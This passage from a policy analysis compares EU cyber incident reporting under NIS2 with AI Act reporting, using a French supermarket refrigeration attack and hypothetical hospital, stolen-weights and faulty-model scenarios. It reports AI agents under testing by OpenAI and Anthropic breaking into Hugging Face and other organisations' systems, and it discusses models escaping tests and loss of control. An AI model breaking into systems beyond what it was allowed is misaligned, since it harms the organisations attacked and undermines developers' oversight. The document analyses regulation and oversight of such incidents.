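ENISA, the Commission, Europol's cybercrime centre, the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe then issued a joint warning. They urged organisations to reduce their exposure immediately and to read their national teams' advisories. They also reminded companies of their duties under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported the warning on 5 November.

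The warning came three days after the second wave but 24 days after the French alert. The EU's joint statement on the Ivanti flaws in 2024 had been similarly slow. A joint warning in mid-October could have given shops outside France two weeks to act. Many would probably have ignored it, but a message from the EU might have persuaded a Swedish or Irish chain that this was more than a French problem.

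The crisis managers did better than after the airport attack, because they met within a day or so. But the decision to meet was easier, because France had just suffered a similar attack and the new one was obvious in several countries at once.

### Does NIS2 cover supermarkets?

NIS2 covers some food companies, but many supermarkets fall outside it. Annex II lists food businesses "engaged in wholesale distribution and industrial production and processing" but doesn't mention retail. A company that only runs shops therefore seems to be outside the directive, while one that also supplies other shops as a wholesaler can be covered. The obligations also depend on the organisation's size, as Outlook India notes.

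Suppose two Belgian companies each run 20 supermarkets and lose €2 million of food in the same attack, but only one also has a wholesale business. That company would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours. The other would not have to report the attack unless Belgian law went further than the directive.

In France, even wholesalers and food factories had no NIS2 duty to report, because the country hadn't finished transposing the directive. Retailers could report voluntarily. The attack was so visible that the authorities hardly needed reports to learn of it, but reports would have helped them establish which controllers were affected and how the hackers got in.

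The Cyber Resilience Act's new reporting duties for manufacturers may not have filled the gap. If the hackers guessed weak passwords on exposed devices, a manufacturer could argue that its product wasn't at fault and it had nothing to report. No manufacturer is publicly known to have filed a report about the attacks.

### Did any government call the attacks large-scale?

No government is publicly known to have classified either wave as a large-scale incident. Taken separately, neither clearly meets the legal definition. The October attack hit one country, which coped. The November attack hit just over 100 sites in up to 12 countries, which would average only about ten per country.

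The case for the classification is stronger if the two waves count as one incident. France suffered serious damage in October, so only one other member state would need to have suffered a significant impact. But governments would first need evidence that the waves were linked. Strubel said the methods were similar but that nothing yet confirmed the same attacker was responsible. The forensic investigation could take months, which could delay a classification meant to speed up the response.

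The public record on the EU's other crisis tools is thin:

| Tool | What was publicly known by mid-November |
|---|---|
| IPCR | No known activation |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | No request, and the Commission mentioned the Cyber Solidarity Act only as one of its existing tools |
| ENISA incident review | None announced |
| Commission's Security College | Commissioner Hansen promised to raise the attacks there, with no published outcome |

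The Reserve would have been of limited use anyway, because companies that only do retail are outside the sectors it can help. Most shops also needed a refrigeration contractor to reconfigure a controller more than they needed security experts.

An incident review would be much more valuable. ENISA could find out which teams received the French warning, which retailers they contacted before 2 November and how many of those retailers acted. But governments would have to approve the review, and it might force some of them to admit that they hadn't passed the warning on to anyone.

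### France accuses Iran

On 9 November the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, publicly blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack and summoned the Iranian ambassador. The French agencies named the Shahid Kaveh unit and three alleged associates, and said the unit worked through front groups that posed as independent hackers. The accusation came during a war involving Iran that began in February and had already led to several alleged cyberattacks.

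The agencies based their conclusion on the servers used in the sabotage, similarities with the unit's earlier attacks and traces of Farsi. Prosecutors added that some of the internet addresses belonged to devices in Iran. Farsi text is weak evidence on its own because an attacker can plant it, and internet addresses have the same weakness to some extent. The link to earlier attacks is stronger evidence, but outsiders can't fully check it. Reuters could not establish exactly how France had reached its conclusion.

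The head of Lupovis, a security company, instead blamed a group backed by Russia. According to 24 Chasa, his researchers had studied attacks on their decoy systems and found servers that Russian groups had used before. But hackers can rent or reuse each other's servers, and whoever attacked the decoys may not have attacked the shops. France's case is better supported, particularly as Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion.

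Iran's mission to the United Nations didn't respond to Reuters' questions on the day of the accusation. Iran has since rejected the accusation, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Hackerangriffe auf Kühlsysteme* (2026).

The Paris prosecutor opened a formal judicial investigation the same day and said her office was seeking international arrest warrants. The investigation could also give the Council evidence to defend its sanctions in court if the people listed challenge them.

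### What has the Council done since?

Barrot promised sanctions "at the European level" against those responsible. The High Representative, Kaja Kallas, called for a strong response and said EU foreign ministers could discuss it the following week. After they met on 16 November, she said the EU was preparing sanctions against Iran, according to B.T.'s *EU forbereder sanktioner mod Iran efter cyberangreb i Frankrig* (2026).

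The Council did adopt a cyber listing that day, but it was for attacks by a pro-Russian group (Council of the EU, *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities*, 2026). As of 17 November, the Council was not publicly known to have sanctioned anyone over the refrigeration attacks.

Deutschlandfunk reports that the EU would add to its existing sanctions on Iran, imposed over the country's nuclear programme and human rights abuses, among other things. It is unclear whether that means adding people to one of the Iran lists or to the list under the EU's separate cyber sanctions regime. The cyber regime seems the better fit because it already covers attacks that do serious damage in a member state.

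The EU began preparing these sanctions within five weeks of the attack, whereas most of its earlier cyber sanctions took years. France has made a quick decision easier by publishing names and evidence, but all 27 governments still have to agree. Any sanctions based on the French accusation would cover only the October attack, since no government has publicly blamed anyone for the November one.

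## How does AI incident reporting in the EU compare with cyber incident reporting?

The EU regulates artificial intelligence separately from cybersecurity, under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which has its own reporting duties. Companies that supply AI systems for sensitive uses, such as policing or medical care, must report serious incidents to national regulators. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In late 2026 only the duty to report to the AI Office has any practical effect.

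### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 3(49), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination
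- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition quite broad. An AI scan reader that misses a tumour may indirectly cause the patient serious harm if a doctor relies on it. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions.

The infrastructure category is much narrower, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. If a faulty AI system rather than ransomware had shut down the airport check-in desks in September 2025, NIS2 would have treated the failure much like the real attack. Under the AI Act, it probably would not have fallen in the infrastructure category, because the airports recovered within days. Cancelled flights alone don't clearly fit any of the other categories.

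### The two reporting channels

Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, policing and sorting emergency patients, and AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, reports to the market surveillance authority (the regulator that checks products already on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. If the exact location is unknown, the draft guidance goes by the place of business of the organisation using the system, according to the law firm Freshfields.

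Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in this category. Companies that make these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, does so for companies that choose to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

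The deadlines for high-risk systems come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. Those for models come from the Code, as summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
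| Widespread infringement: a breach of people's rights under EU law that affects several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Every 4 weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

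These are outer limits. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could destroy evidence of the cause.

Signatories of the Code must also look for incidents themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risks, they have to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and outsiders a clear way to report problems. A model maker needs these sources because other companies build its model into their products, so it may never see the harm directly.

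The amending law of July 2026 made an exception for some high-risk systems. If one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, it usually reports to the AI Office instead of a national regulator. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office must promptly send the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If an American company has its legal representative in Dublin and its recruitment tool discriminates against applicants in Greece, this rule requires the AI Office to inform Ireland but not Greece.

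### What applies in late 2026?

The duty on model makers has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The amending law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 73 was not postponed and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it seems to bind nobody until December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. This exemption will cover a recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2026, for example.

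Under this exemption, a hospital might use an unchanged system until 2035 without its maker having to report an incident under Article 73. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and took comments until 7 November. The first aim in the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that shows regulators harmful patterns. The draft covers only high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists Commission guidance issued between May and July 2026 on high-risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on serious incidents. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version, although the postponement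 has made it less urgent.

### The two regimes side by side

| | NIS2 | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The organisation whose services or systems are affected | The provider of the system | The maker of the model |
| Trigger | Severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, actual or possible | Harm listed in Article 3(49), with a link to the system | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code |
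| First deadline | 24 hours | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | National CSIRT or competent authority | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Onward sharing | Other affected states and ENISA, where appropriate and without undue delay | The Commission, immediately and in every case | No fixed duty on the AI Office in Article 55 |
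| Maximum fine | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones | Set by national law, or €15 million or 3% of turnover if the AI Office is in charge | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Responders behind the recipient | The CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe and the Cybersecurity Reserve | None | None |

When a fine has both a fixed amount and a percentage, the higher one is normally the maximum. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, isn't on the Act's list of provisions that carry the €15 million maximum, so each country sets its own penalties for failing to report. But the AI Office can apply that maximum to any breach by the companies it supervises, so two providers that hide the same kind of death could face very different fines.

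The AI Act has stricter rules than NIS2 on sharing information. A market surveillance authority must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, even if it has taken no action itself. NIS2 gives authorities more discretion over sharing, which proved a weakness in the airport case. But the AI Act's duty to notify is of limited use if the first report arrives after two weeks.

The bodies that receive the reports also do different jobs. A CSIRT helps the victim contain the damage. A market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a product off the market. That power is useful when a product is dangerous, but the authority has no technicians to send and no network of colleagues on call at night. A company may also be more reluctant to contact a regulator than a team that would help it.

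### An AI failure in a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Porto uses an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A Dutch company makes the system and first sold it in September 2028, after all the postponed rules had taken effect. Early on Monday 6 November 2028, an update makes it put some urgent patients at the end of the queue. At 08:00 doctors notice the error and switch the system off. The hospital turns ambulances away for nine hours while staff sort the patients by hand. On Tuesday at 14:00, doctors conclude that the delay probably contributed to the death of a patient who had waited four hours.

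If the software isn't legally a medical device, these are the latest dates for each report:

| Latest time | Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 November, 08:00 | Hospital | NIS2 early warning | Portuguese CSIRT |
| Tuesday 7 November, as soon as doctors suspect the link | Hospital | Notice of the death | The Dutch company, then the Portuguese market surveillance authority |
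| Thursday 9 November, 08:00 | Hospital | NIS2 incident notification | Portuguese CSIRT |
| Friday 17 November | Dutch company | AI Act report on the death | Portuguese market surveillance authority |
| Saturday 9 December | Hospital | NIS2 final report, if it sent the notification on 9 November | Portuguese CSIRT |

The company has to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, so it shouldn't wait until 17 November. If the patient had survived with serious injuries, the limit would have been 22 November. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure doesn't apply, because the emergency department was working normally again that evening. If nobody had been harmed, the hospital would still have had to report the disruption under NIS2, but the company wouldn't have had to report anything under Article 73.

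A Spanish hospital using the same software could hear of the problem by either route. The Portuguese CSIRT could warn its Spanish counterpart on Tuesday if it judged this appropriate. The market surveillance authority would have to notify the Commission, but might not do so until it received the company's report ten days later.

Software that ranks patients by their symptoms would probably be a medical device. Makers of medical devices already have to report serious incidents under Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which also allows up to ten days for a death. To avoid double reporting, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits their AI reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The Dutch company would therefore report the death once, under the medical device rules. It would file an AI Act report only if it found such a breach, for example that the system had ranked women with heart attacks below men with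 the same symptoms.

The hospital must still file its NIS2 reports in either case, because the rule relieves only the provider. Two authorities would then receive separate accounts of the same incident, and nothing in Article 73 requires them to compare the reports.

Article 73(9) sets a similar rule for the listed high-risk uses. If another EU law already imposes "equivalent" reporting duties on the provider, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The article doesn't name the equivalent laws, but NIS2 would be a poor candidate because its reports go to teams that repair networks and can't take an unsafe product off the market.

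If the Dutch company had built its system on another company's general-purpose model, that model's maker might also report the death. Under the Code, it would have ten days to tell the AI Office, starting when it learned that its model was involved. It could learn this late, since the hospital isn't its customer.

### Warning first or finding a link first

The hospital has to send its NIS2 warning before anyone knows what went wrong. Under Article 73, however, an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. The 15-day limit for reporting runs from the day the provider or the user becomes aware of the serious incident. A provider could argue that it isn't "aware", and that the 15 days don't start, until it has some evidence that the AI system led to the harm.

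The rules soften this by accepting a suspicion in the case of a death and by letting a provider file an incomplete report and finish it later. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model disrupted infrastructure is also enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but the 15-day limit for other harms starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

It makes sense to require some link between the AI system and the harm. Patients die in hospitals every day, and many hospitals will soon use AI for something. If hospitals that use AI had to report every death, regulators would receive thousands of reports that had nothing to do with AI.

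AI failures are also harder to notice than most cyber incidents. Staff can see that a check-in desk has frozen, but a wrong ranking looks like any other. Suppose the Porto system misjudges one urgent patient in 200 and the hospital treats 60 urgent patients a day. It would make a dangerous mistake about once every three days, and staff might blame a busy shift. Across 50 hospitals there would be 15 such mistakes a day, and anyone with all the records could easily see the pattern. But no single hospital would have enough evidence of a link to start the process that brings the records together.

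An early notice of suspected AI involvement would help with this. It could go to the regulator within a day or two and contain little more than the product, its version and what staff had seen, with no finding about the cause. The provider would keep its existing deadlines for the full report.

### Near misses

If an AI triage system puts a heart attack patient at the bottom of the list and a nurse moves him to the top in time to prevent his death, the error isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, because nobody was harmed. Most near misses also fall outside the NIS2 reporting duty, although it does cover incidents that could still cause severe disruption.

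The AI Act covers some near misses. Once the postponed rules apply, Article 20 will require a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to investigate and inform the regulator, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches can also apply before anyone is harmed, such as when a thief copies a model. But Article 20 depends on the provider's own view of the risk, and many near misses will look too minor to report when considered one at a time.

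This gap has already come up in practice. Hennis's *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) argues that one episode at OpenAI fell below the Act's threshold. Companies can also report more than they have to. Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) says OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required. However, this is the only account of the filing, and Hennis writes for a company that sells AI compliance training.

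Aviation shows that compulsory reporting of near misses is possible. Under Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers and engineers must report events that could have endangered an aircraft, normally within 72 hours, and the law limits how far employers can punish them for honest mistakes. Aviation has far fewer organisations and much clearer procedures than AI, so a duty to report every AI near miss would be unworkable. It would be more realistic to limit the duty to high-risk systems and to errors that could have killed someone.

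### Industry's objections

Companies complain most often about duplication, because the AI Act adds to the overlapping reporting duties under NIS2, the GDPR and product law. The rules against double reporting remove some of this duplication, but they don't help when a hospital and its supplier each owe a report. The proposed single entry point wouldn't solve the problem either, because the AI Act wasn't among the laws it was meant to cover.

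Another complaint is that companies can't tell what to report. Latham & Watkins wrote that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which also gives companies some leeway. The complaint is fair, particularly for model makers, because the draft guidance doesn't cover them. But it supports clearer thresholds more than fewer reports. The Commission set numerical thresholds for cloud companies under NIS2 and could do something similar here, for instance by specifying how much lost data or how many affected users make a breach serious.

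Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code's five-day limit for reporting security breaches gives that argument some support, since the Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), does not include them. But Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect those models against theft, so it is reasonable for the AI Office to want to know when the protection fails.

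Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. According to act legal, reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the authority that receives the report can also fine the company or withdraw its product, and a patient's lawyer may still ask for the report in court. Regulators could reduce the fear by lowering fines for companies that report promptly and raising them for companies that conceal incidents.

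In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council accepted part of the industry's case, acknowledging in the amending law that delays in technical standards and national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They gave companies more time to comply but did not change the reporting deadlines in Article 73.

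## What would the EU do in an AI emergency today?

If an AI failure suddenly became dangerous in several countries, the AI Office would probably hear of it from the company responsible. It could put legal pressure on that company, but it would have no network of national crisis managers to help it judge the damage. Ministers could still meet through the IPCR, which is open to any kind of crisis.

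EU law doesn't define an AI emergency. It could be a cyberattack carried out with AI, a model that acts outside its developer's control, a stolen model or a faulty one. The cyber system can already deal with attacks carried out with AI, because responders have to find the intruder and restore the systems whether or not the attacker used AI. One such attack, on the Commission, became public in November 2026. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found*. The Commission took several applications offline and convened its highest internal crisis body, according to a Politico story relayed in WAM's *AI tools used in cyberattack on European Commission* (2026). It is less clear whether the cyber system would cover the other emergencies.

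### Who could act?

The AI Office has the strongest powers, but only over companies that make general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk and impose fines. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It regards informal talks as its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

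The AI Office's formal powers escalate in steps. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it requests information from a company, stating the legal basis and a deadline. If the answer is insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Article 93 covers the measures the company must take. These articles set no emergency timetable, so the AI Office could demand an answer within a day or take months.

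The EU AI Office would have few people to handle an emergency. Around 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of european commissions ai office*. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

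Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules. After informing the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act, the Commission can use its powers in response, but it doesn't have to. The panel isn't publicly known to have sent an alert.

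The panel has 60 seats, with at least one expert from each member state. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) argued that the EU should recruit specialists who have tested advanced models instead of filling national quotas. That experience would matter in an emergency, when the AI Office would need someone who could interpret a developer's test results the same evening.

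National market surveillance authorities can order a dangerous AI system off the market. They notify the Commission through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, where other countries can also see the alerts. These alerts are the closest AI equivalent to warnings between CSIRTs, but in practice the system won't receive incident reports under the AI Act until December 2027.

| Task | Cyber incident | AI failure without a cyberattack |
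|---|---|---|
| Technical analysis across borders | CSIRTs Network | The developer and the AI Office's staff |
| Outside expertise | ENISA and private providers | Scientific panel |
| Judging the consequences in each country | EU-CyCLONe | No standing network |
| Extra responders | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | None |
| Political decisions | IPCR | IPCR |

The AI Board does mostly policy work, though it looks like a candidate for the missing operational level because every member state has a seat. It held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expected the next in early March, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Act does not give it duty officers, a situation report or a procedure for calling members at night.

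If an AI failure disrupted hospitals in six countries, the AI Office could ask the developer what had gone wrong. But to find out how many patients had to go elsewhere, it would have to contact six health ministries or ask EU-CyCLONe for help, even though the failure might not count as a cyber incident.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face intrusion, and when?

The best real test so far is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the platform while OpenAI was testing them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

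On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had announced the day before that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act, according to an earlier story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, although Hennis doubts that the Act required it to.

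The Commission couldn't compel anyone to answer questions until 2 August. It first used its new powers in the last week of that month, when it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Accounts differ on what the companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, the group of more than 30 had to explain their training data and compliance with copyright law. A separate set of requests, to developers the Commission didn't name, covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The figure of 30 therefore doesn't reliably show how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

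In October, press accounts, including Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission was apparently still only gathering information. On 9 November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that opening investigations was one possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

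Three days earlier, on 6 November, the AI Office had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The scientific panel, which had held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

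The questions went out 16 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Under NIS2, a company must indicate within 24 hours whether an incident could have a cross-border impact. The AI Office was still trying to find this out in November. Virkkunen said the companies did send reports, but the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

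Some of the delay is easy to defend, because the powers were new and by August the AI Office was investigating an attack that was already over. The companies told the Commission, but nothing public indicates that it passed the information on to national authorities, the CSIRTs Network or EU-CyCLONe. If the agents had gone on to attack a hospital in Spain, Spanish responders might have had to work out for themselves what they were dealing with.

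### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Office's powers may not cover an incident of this kind. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some legal experts conclude that the Act doesn't apply to these incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

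The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but this probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act describes such testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, and an escape is unplanned. Article 55 is a better argument, because it requires the makers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. A company could reply that the duty covers only models it has placed on the market.

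Until a court decides, a developer could contest an order during an emergency involving an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which makes them less likely to refuse outright to cooperate. A company that hadn't signed could contest an order more easily.

### A stolen model

Suppose that on Tuesday 8 December 2026, at 09:00, an American AI company with its main European office in Dublin confirms that someone has copied the weights of its most powerful model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model without the company's safeguards. All services still work, so customers notice nothing.

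The company might have to report the theft to two bodies. If it also counts as a cloud provider under NIS2, it must warn the Irish CSIRT by 09:00 on Wednesday, because the theft of trade secrets makes an incident significant. If it has signed the Code, it must also tell the AI Office by Sunday. If it is neither a cloud provider nor a signatory, it must still report to the AI Office, but has no fixed deadline.

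The CSIRT and the AI Office would then each have only part of the information they need, and neither has a clear duty to contact the other. The CSIRT could share the thief's IP addresses with other countries, but it wouldn't know how dangerous the model was. The AI Office could know from the company's safety reports that the model was unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems.

Escalation would probably stall at the next step. The theft hasn't disrupted anything so far, so it doesn't count as a large-scale incident. EU-CyCLONe can discuss a "potential" large-scale incident, but someone would have to persuade its members that the theft qualifies. The AI Office's strongest power is to withdraw the model from sale, which wouldn't help either because it would cut off paying customers without affecting the stolen copy.

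Police could still look for the thief, cloud companies could check whether anyone had started running an unfamiliar large model on their machines, and power companies could bring forward repairs to the systems the stolen model was best at attacking. Ireland, which holds the Council Presidency until the end of December, could open an IPCR monitoring page or activate information sharing, but someone would first have to explain to its officials why an incident with no victims deserved their attention.

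### A faulty model with no intruder

Suppose that on Friday 11 December an update makes another company's model overstate the safe dose of a common heart medicine in several languages. Health advice apps in 12 member states use the model. By Sunday evening hospitals have treated 36 people for overdoses, an average of three per country, and one of them has died.

The apps are working, so their makers see no outage to report under NIS2. The doctors see a few patients who took too many pills. If the case enters the system early, it will probably come through health authorities, which have an EU early warning system for cross-border threats, including those of unknown origin. A Belgian poison centre might notice on Monday that two families had consulted the same app. The app's maker would then call the model's developer. The developer's ten-day deadline for reporting the death under the Code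 would start only then.

The response to this emergency would stall at the start because no one would know there was a problem. Once the developer knew, the AI Office's powers would suit the problem well, because one company could fix the fault. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could restore the previous version within hours, and would hardly need an order. If customers were running downloaded copies, each would have to replace its own, much as organisations had to repair their own computers after the CrowdStrike update.

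Warning people who had already read the wrong advice would be slower. Only the app companies know who those people are, and the AI Office may have no list of the companies. EU-CyCLONe could collect the information country by country, but its task is to manage cybersecurity incidents, and wrong answers may not count as one. A lawyer could argue that they do, because the NIS2 definition of an incident includes compromising the "integrity" of a service. Crisis managers would lose time if they had to settle that question before meeting.

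Ministers could activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) without settling whether an AI emergency counts as a cyber incident, and the solidarity clause mentions man-made disasters of any kind. This makes the political level easier to reach than the operational level that should prepare its decisions.

### What did the Commission plan in July?

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 7 July, shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. It deals mainly with AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, and much of it is about finding and fixing software flaws faster.

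Several of the actions would help before an emergency. The Commission wants an EU centre of expertise for evaluating AI models by 2027, which could give early warning of dangerous abilities. By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence. Member states should also use spare days from the Cybersecurity Reserve to scan for weaknesses that AI could exploit.

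In the plan, the Commission also promises a "European Blueprint" by the end of 2026, which is separate from the Cyber Blueprint. It would set out how developers can give European organisations access to AI with advanced cyber abilities, without imposing new obligations on developers. It should also include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government cuts off that access. A cutoff is the only emergency for which the Commission promised a specific response plan. Those measures address Europe's dependence on foreign AI and would not help if a model were harming people.

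The European Commission encourages member states to assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure in the NIS Cooperation Group and, where appropriate, with the AI Board. It also says ENISA should explore how to help AI companies share information about threats. Both measures would bring cyber and AI officials together, but the Cooperation Group is a policy forum. The plan doesn't name the CSIRTs Network, EU-CyCLONe or the IPCR, or set out how an alarm at the AI Office should reach any of them.

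### What have others proposed?

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, borrows more directly from cybersecurity by adapting incident response to AI developers. A developer would prepare to limit what a released model can do, restrict who can use it or shut it down, and its contracts would warn customers that this could happen. This would suit the heart medicine case, where the developer can fix the problem. It would do little about stolen weights, so the paper also recommends that developers keep control over access to their models.

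*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines how the US federal government could prepare for AI emergencies, drawing on cybersecurity, counterterrorism and pandemic planning. Its scenarios include the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model. Unlike the US government, the AI Office has no intelligence services or police of its own, so a European version would need to involve national authorities from the start.

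In November 2026, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to use all of the AI Office's powers, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to check developers' claims itself and to support an international Technology Stability Board, an idea from Canada. Independent checks would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where the Commission depended on what the companies told it. But more enforcement wouldn't by itself give the EU anyone to coordinate the response in 12 countries.

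### How far does the comparison with cyber hold?

The organisation that reports a cyber incident is usually the victim and wants help, while the one that reports an AI incident is usually the developer, which may be reporting its own mistake to the authority that can fine it. The developer therefore has a reason to wait, and Virkkunen's remark suggests that even a willing company may not know what to report. Some cyber reporters are in a similar position. Manufacturers already have to report flaws in their own products under the Cyber Resilience Act, and cloud companies report their own outages under NIS2 and can also be fined.

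The AI Office can also get information from whistleblowers, through an anonymous channel, and from companies that build on someone else's model, through a separate one, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Its public complaints tool is less useful here because it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model makers. All of these channels are for reporting suspected breaches of the law. In an emergency, it would be better to let victims tell a CSIRT that they suspect AI was involved, and have the CSIRT inform the AI Office within hours.

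A second objection is that the expertise is concentrated in a few companies, mostly outside the EU. The European Commission admits that most leading organisations that test models before release are based elsewhere too. But European responders also depended on American companies during the Viasat, CrowdStrike and Collins Aerospace incidents, and coordination could still help with the consequences. With so few developers, responders would also have fewer companies to contact.

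The dependence is greater with AI, though, because only the developer may be able to explain or correct a model's behaviour, whereas a technician can disconnect a compromised device without asking its manufacturer. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, which shows that outside experts can examine a model before an emergency. But this was only an offer, and an emergency plan needs access that a company can't withdraw once the emergency begins.

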